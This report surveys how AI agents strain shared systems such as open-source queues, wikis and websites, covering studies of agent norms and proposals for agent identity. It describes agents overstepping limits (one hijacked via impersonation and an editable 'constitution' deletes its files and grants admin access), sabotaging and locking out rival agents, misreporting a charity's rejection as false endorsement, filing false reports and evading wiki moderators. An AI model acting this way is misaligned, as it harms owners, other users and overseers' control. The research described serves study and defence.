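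This policy makes sense if the maintainers' own agents can write the code. An outsider who has noticed a bug still knows something the maintainers don't, but the outsider's AI-written fix may save them no work, because they have to review it as carefully as code from their own agents. Refusing outside code also closes newcomers' usual route to becoming maintainers, so some projects instead accept code from anyone a trusted member vouches for.

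The policy also moves the maintainers' review queue to bug reports and discussions, which take even less effort to write than code. GitHub is already developing a similar cap for both.

### Agents that sort the queue

Other projects use their own agents to handle what arrives. By late June 2026, the AI SDK, a toolkit from the cloud company Vercel, had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and requests) and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up one agent to reproduce each reported bug, another to write a fix and a third to review the fix. A person then decides whether to merge it. Four weeks later, the company said its agents were writing 25% to 35% of merged pull requests and closing 70% to 80% of issues.

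Schott has a similar system at Astro, a toolkit for building websites. Before any maintainer looks at a bug report, an agent reproduces the bug and asks the person who reported it to confirm that the proposed fix works. He told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, but that this had "totally shifted in the last six months".

Both accounts come from people who built the systems, and Schott has since released a toolkit for building more of them. Some of the closed issues may also not have been solved. Still, reducing a permanent backlog to a manageable weekly list is a larger effect than anyone has reported for caps.

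Vercel prefers its own agents to those of strangers. Its engineer Lars Grammel explained that after an agent whose instructions stay the same has repeatedly fixed a certain kind of bug, maintainers learn how far to trust it. A stranger's agent can change without notice, so it can't easily earn the same trust. Maintainers who run the agents themselves can again judge a contributor by its past work, as they could when contributors had lasting names.

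Simpler automation is more popular than AI review. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open source practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt, and 73% chose stricter automated tests, while 48% chose AI reviewers. But maintainers said only 42 of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined had failed to build. They more often said a change was pointless or made no sense, which automated tests usually can't detect.

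### A queue that nobody may close

Maintainers can refuse a submission, cap the number they receive or stop accepting them, but an English council deciding a planning application must by law take into account every comment that arrives during the consultation. The consultation normally lasts at least 21 days, and anyone may object, wherever they live. For most small developments, the council has eight weeks to decide. If it takes longer without the applicant's agreement, the applicant can appeal.

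The number of objections matters less than what is in them. The council must consider a valid point about traffic or loss of light even if only one person makes it, and it can disregard 500 complaints about falling house prices. In a traditional campaign, hundreds of residents might sign the same letter, which a planning officer would have to read only once. With AI, each resident can send a different letter that cites different policies, and the officer has to read them all to see whether any raises a new point. At six minutes each, 20 letters about one application take two hours to read, and 500 take 50 hours.

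The officer can't safely stop reading at the hundredth letter, because the only neighbour who knows that the site floods may have written the last one. If the council overlooks a relevant objection, a court can overturn its decision. The curl project is in a similar position with valid vulnerability reports, but it can decide for itself what counts as a vulnerability and how long to take.

The council could have an AI system group the letters by the points they raise, so that the officer reads one full account of each point and skims the rest. That might cut the work from 50 hours to ten. But the council would still be responsible for any point the system missed, so someone would need to check a sample of the letters against the groups. If this doesn't save enough time, the council must hire more officers or let the applicant wait.

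## Do agents keep a shared system's norms when they meet other agents there?

A maintainer or a planning officer can decide how to treat an agent's submission, but where agents mostly meet other agents, they have to decide how to treat one another. Members of small communities maintained norms by explaining them to newcomers, warning one another and remembering who had misbehaved. The evidence on whether agents do the same comes from simulations and from a few deployments in which people often told the agents what to do.

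### Whom agents trust

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week test in February 2026. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

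The agents did most of what strangers asked as long as it didn't look harmful. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got one agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when a researcher asked for that instead. Strangers could also use up an owner's resources. After one sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, the mail server stopped working.

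One researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. The agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative access.

Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" with instructions for the agent to follow. The agent refused about half the time, but always gave in once the researcher reworded the instruction. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted.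 If an agent follows a community's written rules, anyone who can edit those rules can control it, which is a particular risk on wikis.

The agents did refuse some requests consistently. One would not forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another would not alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to. An agent also refused to post a disguised message after decoding it. The message was meant to make other agents reveal their identifiers and spread false news.

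The agents refused only requests that resembled well-known kinds of fraud or tampering. A shared system's norms mostly concern actions that look innocent one at a time, such as sending an email, reserving a slot or requesting a page, and the agents tended to do these for anyone who asked. Better-configured agents might have done better, since the researchers gave untrusted people direct access, against the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents.

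### Agents that write to strangers

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives a group of agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. It began in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

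On 25 December 2025, the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". Willison found this when he looked into a thank-you email that had infuriated Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The project's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, describes "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After two other programmers complained, the agents began to design ways of asking for consent first. Gizmodo reported that Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

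Someone who gets one unwanted email can't tell that it is part of a mass mailing. The agents had a group chat in which any of them could have objected to the number of emails, but they changed their behavior only after outsiders complained.

In another project, the agents built a website to help poor people check which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful, then repeated and exaggerated the claim in later emails. They eventually told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Each agent could have checked the claim against the original reply, but they trusted the shared record.

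By the time of a recent fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, rules barred AI Village's agents from contacting strangers. But people now receive unsolicited emails from agents outside AI Village too. Schneier (2026) published one in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender described itself as an autonomous agent, but that can't show how much a person was involved.

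### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents where TomWikiAssist posted its warning, is designed to let people read but not post. To register an agent, a person gave it a link to the site's instructions. The agent signed up through the API, and the person claimed the account by posting a code on X. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in the first weeks.

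In February 2026, the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed. It held about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site neither limited how many agents one person could register nor checked that an account belonged to an AI. Warnings from several accounts may therefore come from one person, who may have written them by hand.

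Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 accounts. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "should" and "how to". By this measure, 18.4% of posts were action-inducing. They also searched the comments for words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which they treated as signs of norm enforcement. Comments containing these words were more common under action-inducing posts than under others.

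This is weak evidence that agents enforce norms. A post advising others to use strong passwords would count as action-inducing, and a reply agreeing that weak ones are risky would count as enforcement. The site also had only about one comment for every seven posts, and agreement was more common than warnings. Manik and Wang could not see whether any agent followed an instruction or dropped one after a warning. They also assumed that agents had written everything on the site.

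### How far people shaped the results

People started most of the agents' actions in "Agents of Chaos". The agents could schedule their own work, but rarely did and kept asking for instructions. Two agents once seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers later set up such a loop themselves, it ran for about an hour before the agents ended it.

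In AI Village, people usually chose the goals, and an automatic message prodded agents that had stopped working. The agents chose to email famous programmers, but they probably would not have done so with a different goal.

Human prompting is less of a problem for evidence about weaknesses, because any large shared system will have users who give agents careless or malicious instructions. An agent that hands over emails to a persistent stranger is vulnerable, whoever started the conversation. But prompting makes it hard to tell which norms agents would develop on their own, or how often they would break them. Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that certain failures are possible, and did not try to estimate how common they are.

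### One agent for each user or one for everyone

Controlled studies can hold the instructions constant and change one thing at a time. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served all the users. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, in four simulated settings:

- *Compute budget.* Between four and 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs.
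- *Merge queue.* Four programmers want fixes merged before a deadline, but there isn't time for all of them.
- *Clinic.* Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- *Group booking.* Between four and 16 people share a food order or a trip, and one of them makes a special request.

The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in each team could message one another.

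| | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams did worse on the compute budget partly because many of their agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Agents that respected other users' jobs sometimes left the group worse off, because nobody else was deciding which jobs mattered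 most.

In the group bookings, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages, 73.1% met the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. Written house rules against overriding other users also helped the Claude teams, but some of their agents still broke the rules.

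Dividing users among agents led to worse results in the study's simulations, but agents putting their own users first is only one possible reason. In the clinic, every agent received new instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's rate without those instructions, even though each patient still had a separate agent.

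### When a shared resource runs short

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that share an energy reserve. A copy of the same model managed each household, with instructions to keep that household's electricity running. The instructions mentioned that heavy use could reduce what the reserve supplied later, but didn't ask the agents to preserve it. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

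The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The four households needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it per round, and the researchers varied its maximum refill per round from 13.75 down to 9.17 kilowatt-hours. They ran each of three models ten times under each of six conditions, for 180 runs of 24 rounds each.

When the reserve could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, the agents almost always kept it at or above half full. When it could replace less, all three models overdrew it. At the lowest rate, the average reserve fell below half full within five to seven rounds. It then refilled more slowly, which reduced the agents' own later supply. At half full, 30 kilowatt-hours, the reserve gained 9.17 per round, but at 15 it would gain only about 6.9.

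The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their demand or contributing more of the electricity they generated by day. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested but patient households would have preserved the reserve. The agents behaved more like households that cared little about later rounds.

The simulation tests whether agents restrain themselves without any governance. They had no monitoring, sanctions or communication, all of which helped people in the cases and experiments Ostrom reviewed, so their failure doesn't show that they would break a rule they had agreed on. But good conduct when a resource is plentiful can be misleading, because the same agents with the same instructions drained the reserve when it refilled about a third more slowly.

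### Copies that act at the same moment

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and only 117 jobs were accepted.

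Agents that act alike can overload a system even if each one makes few requests. Suppose 3,600 agents each check a website once an hour. If they spread out evenly, the site gets one request a second. If they all check on the hour, it gets 3,600 at once, and a server that handles 100 a second will need 36 seconds to answer them all. In both cases, no agent comes close to a normal rate limit.

Groups of agents can do better when the agents differ from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to choose between two resources, A and B, or wait. To finish all eight jobs, a group needed at least six agents to choose A and at least two to choose B. One version of the experiment gave every agent in a group the same random number, and another gave each agent a different one. Agents chose A about equally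 often in the two versions, 160 times out of 216 in one and 158 in the other. But groups whose agents had different numbers had a better mix of choices, and nine of those 24 groups finished every job.

These experiments show that copies can act alike, and that this can cause a collective failure. How often this happens on the open internet is less certain. Anthropic expects more variety there, because the agents will have different histories and run on different models. But thousands of customers of one AI service may ask about the same event in the same hour, and their agents may all try the same website first.

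### When agents reach agreements

Agents sometimes settle conflicts without a person stepping in. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling it about the others. The agents soon began sabotaging one another by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. But with Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. These agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, left one another messages, removed their hostile code and sometimes asked a person to decide. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

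This suggests that newer models can be better at making peace, but the truces often came late. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents locked out the others before changing course, and on a real server the lockout could already have done harm. The three agents also had four hours together and no other agents to deal with, whereas an agent on a busy public system might never meet the same counterpart twice.

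In "Agents of Chaos", a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Nobody had asked them to agree on a policy, but Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future.

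Agents' agreements don't always favour the system they use, however. On DseWiki, agents shared ways to keep their posts out of the moderator's reach.

### Corrections that may not last

Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it was unclear whether Mira would follow it in a later session. Similarly, the impersonation on Discord succeeded because the agent's suspicion did not carry over into the new private channel.

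After every 40 actions, an agent in AI Village decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. According to Kozobarich, agents tend to keep their conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them. In one game, the agents voted out another agent, Claude Code, after a technical failure. An administrator explained that the failure had been real, but the others let the vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The agents also wrote guides for new members but didn't point them out, so newcomers could repeat old mistakes.

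These episodes make it plausible that an agent will forget a warning or a ban and break the same rule again. This is still a conjecture, because none of the episodes included measurements of how agents behaved after a penalty.

### Penalties that agents can misuse

A system that keeps its own record of an agent's conduct doesn't have to rely on the agent's memory. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations: a shared fishery, a social media market and a contest between chatbots. Half the agents in each were inclined to break the rules, either because of their prompts or because the researchers had trained them on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code. Any agent could report another.

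At first, the system immediately removed any agent named in a report. In the market and the contest, badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, these agents' reports were mostly accurate, because overfishing harms every other agent and even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. But agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the system removed most of the fishery's agents within three rounds.

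Ye and Steinhardt then had a small model check the reports and gave each agent a reputation based on the results:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A newcomer starts with a reputation of two thirds. The system checks a report only when the agents reporting the same target have a combined reputation of at least two thirds, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs other agents to report the same target too.

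An agent can exploit this formula by mixing valid reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation is still 12/23, or about 0.52, and two such agents can trigger a check. The researchers' improved version makes each false report count for more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the tenth as 30. Ten false reports then add 165 to the denominator instead of 10, which lowers the agent's reputation to about 0.07, and it would take ten such agents to trigger a check.

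The improved version ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. A harsher method, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, worked better in some cases but punished honest agents for mistakes. In one combination, it did worse than removing agents at random.

In these simulations, a removed agent could not come back. On a site where new names are free, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.07 could register again and return to a reputation of two thirds.

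## Does requiring identity, approval or a sponsor help, and whom does it shut out?

An agent that has ruined its reputation can often register again under a new name, so many proposals for dealing with agents start with identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why people want to identify agents. Websites have at least three reasons, and a scheme that serves one may do nothing for the others.

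### What a website may want to know

| Question | Abuse the answer could stop | Abuse it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is this software or a person? | Bots that take appointments meant for people | An agent that uses its owner's login |
| Who operates it? | One operator flooding a site under thousands of names | Harm by a known operator who ignores complaints |
| Has it behaved well before? | Repeat offences under the same name | A first offence, or a trusted account that someone hijacks |

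Telling software from people is getting harder. A correct password shows that a visitor controls an account, but *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that automated programs can use valid credentials. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that capable agents increasingly defeat them.

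The distinction between people and agents may also matter less than it seems. A driving-test service needs to make sure each learner holds only one slot, whether the learner or a program typed the request. A maintainer would rather have a working fix from an agent than a broken one from a person.

Knowing the operator would have helped more on DseWiki, where one company's agents posted under more than 3,700 names. A single block on that company could have covered all of them.

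### Signed requests

A bot normally states its name in a text field that comes with each request, and anyone can type a false name there. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature, which is much harder to fake. It works in four steps:

1. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs parts of each request with the secret key. It adds the address of the public key and a time when the signature expires.
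3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can allow, limit or block requests from that operator's address.

The rules are still a draft. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, published the first working-group version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, on 1 September 2026.

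Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found only one that did, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six others presented themselves as ordinary Chrome-like browsers and used home or local internet addresses. Google now signs some of its agent's requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of its agent's requests around 12 October without announcing it.

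A website's operator learns almost nothing from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. A site that refused all unsigned requests would turn away nearly all its human readers. It could require signatures only at an entrance for agents, but an agent that looks like a browser can use the human entrance.

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the request, but not who that person is or whether the agent is harmless. Meunier and Major accept that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, and who currently have no good way to prove that an impostor's requests aren't theirs. A dishonest operator can use a signing address as another easily replaced pseudonym.

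Someone who steals a secret key can sign as its owner. The owner can remove the public key, but websites will accept the thief's signatures until they next refresh their copies, which can take up to a day if they refresh daily. An attacker may not need the key, because prompt injection can take over a genuine agent whose requests still carry valid signatures.

A signature from a large AI company also covers everyone who uses its agents, a problem that Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a Hashed User ID that lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent. If one user in 10,000 is abusive, the website can block that user and keep serving the rest. But the website has to trust the AI company to label users honestly, and an abusive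 user may be able to open another account with the company.

### Identifiers tied to an operator

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes linking agents to people or companies that can answer for them. Car number plates work similarly. A passer-by can't tell from a plate who owns the car, but can report the number to someone who can find out.

In such a scheme, an issuer checks the operator's legal identity and keeps a record of it. It then gives each of the operator's agents an identifier and signs the identifier to prevent forgery. A website checks the issuer's signature and logs the agent's actions under that identifier. If the agent causes harm, the website reports the identifier to the issuer, which can contact the operator, cancel the identifier or, if a court orders it, reveal the operator's name.

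Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets some cardholders there authorise an agent to buy things for them, and the shop and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. Banks are well placed to run a system like this because they have already checked who their customers are and can cancel a card.

Wikis and public APIs have no equivalent of the bank. A company that runs agents can issue identifiers to those on its own platform, but it has no incentive to do so for agents that people run on their own computers. An issuer may also check identities poorly, or an operator may register through a shell company. Even an accurate record may not settle who should be held responsible for an agent, since one company may have trained the model, another may have written the agent's software, and someone else may have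 given it the task.

### Proof of being a person

Proof of personhood works much like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, which ties a name to one human being without revealing which one. An issuer makes sure each person gets only one credential, for example by checking an identity document. When someone joins a website, her phone uses the credential to create a pseudonym for that site. If she tries to join again, she gets the same pseudonym.

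A credential holder could still let agents act for her, but they would all share one pseudonym, so rate limits would work again. DseWiki received about 13,000 edits in its busiest week. With a limit of five edits a day for each person, an operator would have needed about 370 people's credentials to post that many.

An operator might be able to rent credentials from other people. If people lent theirs for $5 a month, 370 credentials would cost $1,850 a month. That would discourage someone vandalising a wiki for fun, but not a reseller who can charge hundreds of pounds for a driving test booking. A thief could also use a stolen credential until its owner noticed. The scheme shows only that a person is responsible, and doesn't stop that person behaving badly.

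A government or a large company would most likely have to run the checks. Reid and colleagues note that current methods are hard to scale and often rely on state-issued documents, phone numbers or credit cards. People who lack these would be shut out, as would those who don't trust the issuer. The scheme also makes mistakes more serious, since a person whom a website wrongly bans cannot come back under another name. Someone who vandalized the site as a teenager cannot come back as an adult either, unless the website lets people appeal.

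### Vouching by existing members

Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub) released Vouch in February 2026 for Ghostty, his terminal program. The tool lets trusted members decide who may contribute. mitchellh (2026), in *vouch*, presents it as a replacement for the effort of contributing, which used to filter out many bad contributions.

A project that uses Vouch keeps a public text file of usernames. When someone opens a pull request, a script looks for their name in the file, and the project can set the script to close requests from anyone who isn't listed. A collaborator admits a newcomer by writing "vouch" in a comment. Writing "denounce" adds the person to the file as blocked. Each project chooses its own policy and can also use Vouch to control who opens issues.

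By default, only collaborators with a sufficiently senior role can vouch for others. This stops an operator from using one newly accepted account to admit 50 more, as in the vouching attacks that Douceur described. But Vouch checks only accounts, so a vouched person can still have an agent write every pull request. It also lets bot accounts through automatically.

Projects can also accept one another's lists, so that a newcomer doesn't need a sponsor in each one, but each project then depends on everyone who can edit any of those lists. Suppose five people can vouch for newcomers to a project, and each has a 1% chance of having their account hijacked in a given year. The chance that at least one account is hijacked is about 5%. If the project also accepts the lists of 19 similar projects, 100 people can let someone in, and the chance rises to 63%.

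In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes collecting these lists from across GitHub and calculating a reputation score for each user. A vouch counts for more if it comes from a project with many GitHub stars. The next planned step is to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. A newcomer with one good sponsor might then get into hundreds of projects, but so might an attacker who hijacks the newcomer's account or uses fake accounts to add stars.

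Vouching works best where a newcomer can first show something quicker to judge than code, such as a clear bug report. But an agent can write a good introduction too. People who know nobody in the project and don't like asking for favours may leave. mitchellh calls the system experimental and gives no figures on how many good contributors it turns away.

### What the Australian report recommends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, covers agents that meet strangers' agents on the open internet. It has no shared rulebook to fall back on there, so Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any agent they meet may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An organisation that still wants to deploy its own agent can take one of two approaches:

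- *Narrow the job.* The agent gets only a few tools, follows set procedures and exchanges information in fixed formats that software can check. This suits an agent that answers customers' questions or processes claims.
- *Join voluntary schemes.* A general-purpose agent uses shared identity and reputation services to find others that follow the same standards. The organisation still treats those others as untrusted.

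For the second kind of agent, the recommended precautions include rules on which strangers it may deal with and how much may be at stake. The organisation should also set hard limits on how often its agent acts and how many resources it uses, treat anything an outside tool returns as potentially hostile, and have people attack the agent in tests. Against Sybil attacks, the report suggests proof of personhood, identities tied to a responsible person, and statistical methods to spot groups of false accounts.

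Limiting how often an agent acts would also protect the websites it visits. But website owners can't make other people limit their agents, and the operators who cause the most trouble may be the least likely to do so.

No widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents the way Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because nobody can reliably tell every website that might check it. Issuers can instead make credentials expire quickly. If credentials last an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for at most an hour, but an agent that runs for 30 days has to renew its own 720 times.

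Letting agents create identities freely undermines reputation systems. So does using language models to summarise agents' opinions of one another, because the models tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues conclude that no system in use deals with both problems. They also note that when a failure spreads across several platforms, nobody can order all the platforms to stop.

Until somebody solves these problems, websites need protections that work without identification. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services to check an agent's signature and what its user has permitted, but also to limit the action itself. A service might cap spending, ask the user to confirm anything unusual, and provide a way to undo mistakes. These limits apply both to a hijacked agent and to one that uses its owner's browser and that the site can't tell apart from her.

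### What wikis lost by requiring accounts

Wikipedia's editors have often proposed making everyone register. People without accounts have been responsible for as much as 97% of its vandalism, according to estimates that Hill and Shaw (2020) cite in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*. But most of their edits could still be good, so requiring registration could keep out good edits as well as vandalism.

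Hill and Shaw measured the harm done by such a rule by studying 136 wikis that had begun to require accounts. The wikis were hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom, and many covered games, television shows and other popular culture. They compared each wiki with itself during the eight weeks before and after the change, adjusting for whether it was already growing or shrinking. The table shows their estimates for a typical wiki.

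| Per week | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |
| Edits that someone reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% | −69% to −83% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% | −21% to −45% |
| Lasting text | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −30% to −56% |

The last row counts each word once for every later version of the page that still contains it, up to seven versions, so a long, useful paragraph counts for more than a corrected comma.

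The rule prevented about 34 bad edits a week, but it also prevented 208 good ones, or roughly six for each bad one. In the break-even model's example, a good contribution is worth 10 minutes and a bad one does 40 minutes of damage. At those values, the typical wiki would lose 2,080 minutes' worth of good edits to avoid 1,360 minutes of damage. The rule would break even if each bad edit did about 61 minutes of damage.

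Even people who already had accounts contributed less. Based on the paper's estimates, their unreverted edits fell about 37%. They had to do almost nothing new under the rule, so Hill and Shaw think edits from strangers had been prompting regular members to respond, for example by improving a clumsy new paragraph. The break-even model doesn't include this benefit.

Unreverted edits fell on 86 of the wikis and rose on 50. More wikis lost new contributors than gained them, so the average increase in new accounts came from large gains on a minority of wikis. The wikis chose when to change their rules, and if some acted during a wave of vandalism, part of the fall in bad edits might have happened anyway.

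Asking people to create an account can discourage them from contributing, even when they can decline. *Value of IP Editing* describes an experiment that asked people to register before they edited but let them continue without an account. Registrations rose by 200%, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. Making the option to continue without an account clearer reduced the drop to 15%.

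All this evidence predates AI agents. If agents raised the typical wiki's bad edits from 44 to 70 a week and an account requirement still stopped 77% of them, the requirement would prevent about 2,160 minutes of damage and be slightly better than leaving the wiki open. But agents can fill in a registration form without getting bored or annoyed, so an ordinary account requirement might still keep out many of the same people but few of the agents.

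### Newcomers who get in and then leave

Review can drive people away even when anyone may contribute. Halfaker and colleagues (2013) investigated why the English Wikipedia had been losing active editors since 2007 in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*. They had people read a sample of newcomers' early edits and judge whether each newcomer meant well, then looked at which newcomers stayed.

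They found that experienced editors and automated tools had become more likely to reject well-meaning newcomers' work, and that newcomers whose early work was rejected were less likely to continue. They found no drop in newcomers' quality large enough to explain the loss. Wikipedia had adopted the tools to cope with its rapid growth. Newcomers also found it increasingly hard to change the rules that others applied to them. The study is observational, so other changes on Wikipedia may have contributed to the decline.

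Agents could cause a similar problem by making reviewers suspicious. Suppose a wiki gets 100 human newcomers a week and its editors wrongly take 5% of them for agents. They would turn away about 260 people a year, some of whom might have stayed for a decade.

Open source may already show signs of this. Afroz and colleagues found that projects merged a smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025 than expected, though still about two in five. The obvious explanation is that the submissions got worse, but maintainers may also have become less patient with strangers, and the two effects can't be separated in the data. Even so, a project that rejected all one-time contributors would have refused many changes that it wanted.

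### Should operators bear the burden?

Some people argue that operators should do most of this work. An operator decides to run an agent, benefits from it and can stop it, while the website's owner may learn of it only when something breaks. Cloudflare takes this side in the November article that Rijo covers, arguing that websites bear nearly all the burden of 14 problems it attributes to agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

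Identifying operators makes it possible to hold them liable, which gives them a reason to be careful. Suppose an agent does $1,000 of damage, and victims can identify its operator one time in 20. The operator pays $50 per incident on average, so a precaution that costs $100 isn't worth it to the operator. If identifiers raised the chance to one in two, the average payment would be $500, and the precaution would save the operator money.

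Liability works better for large, traceable harms than for small, scattered ones. Few teachers would sue over 30 edits to an old chemistry wiki. Reid and colleagues add that some harm comes from many actions that are each reasonable, so no single party is clearly at fault. For example, thousands of agents can overload a website even if each stays within its limit.

Opponents worry about who will decide which agents get access. Cloudflare carries over 16% of global internet traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*. The company also sells protection from bots, and one of its employees co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking proposals on agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force without naming its members. None of this shows bad intent, but small mail servers came to depend on decisions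 at Google and Microsoft even though email's authentication rules were sensible.

A large AI company can easily sign its requests and negotiate with Cloudflare if something goes wrong. A student archiving local news or a blind person running a home-made agent may have no one to negotiate with. Meunier and Major's system requires no central registration and is intended to work for small operators too. But a website can choose to admit only the names it recognises, and most of those will belong to large companies.

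Identification also threatens people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as someone who edits an article about a government that jails its critics. Web Bot Auth offers no anonymous mode. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use the key to track that person.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes letting a website recognise welcome bots and limit their requests without linking any request to a particular sender. Tokens are one general way to do this. An issuer might give each approved operator 1,000 tokens a day, using encryption that prevents the issuer from recognising them later. The website accepts each token once, so it can limit an operator's requests without knowing whose they are. However, the website can't send the operator a complaint, and the issuer still decides who gets tokens.

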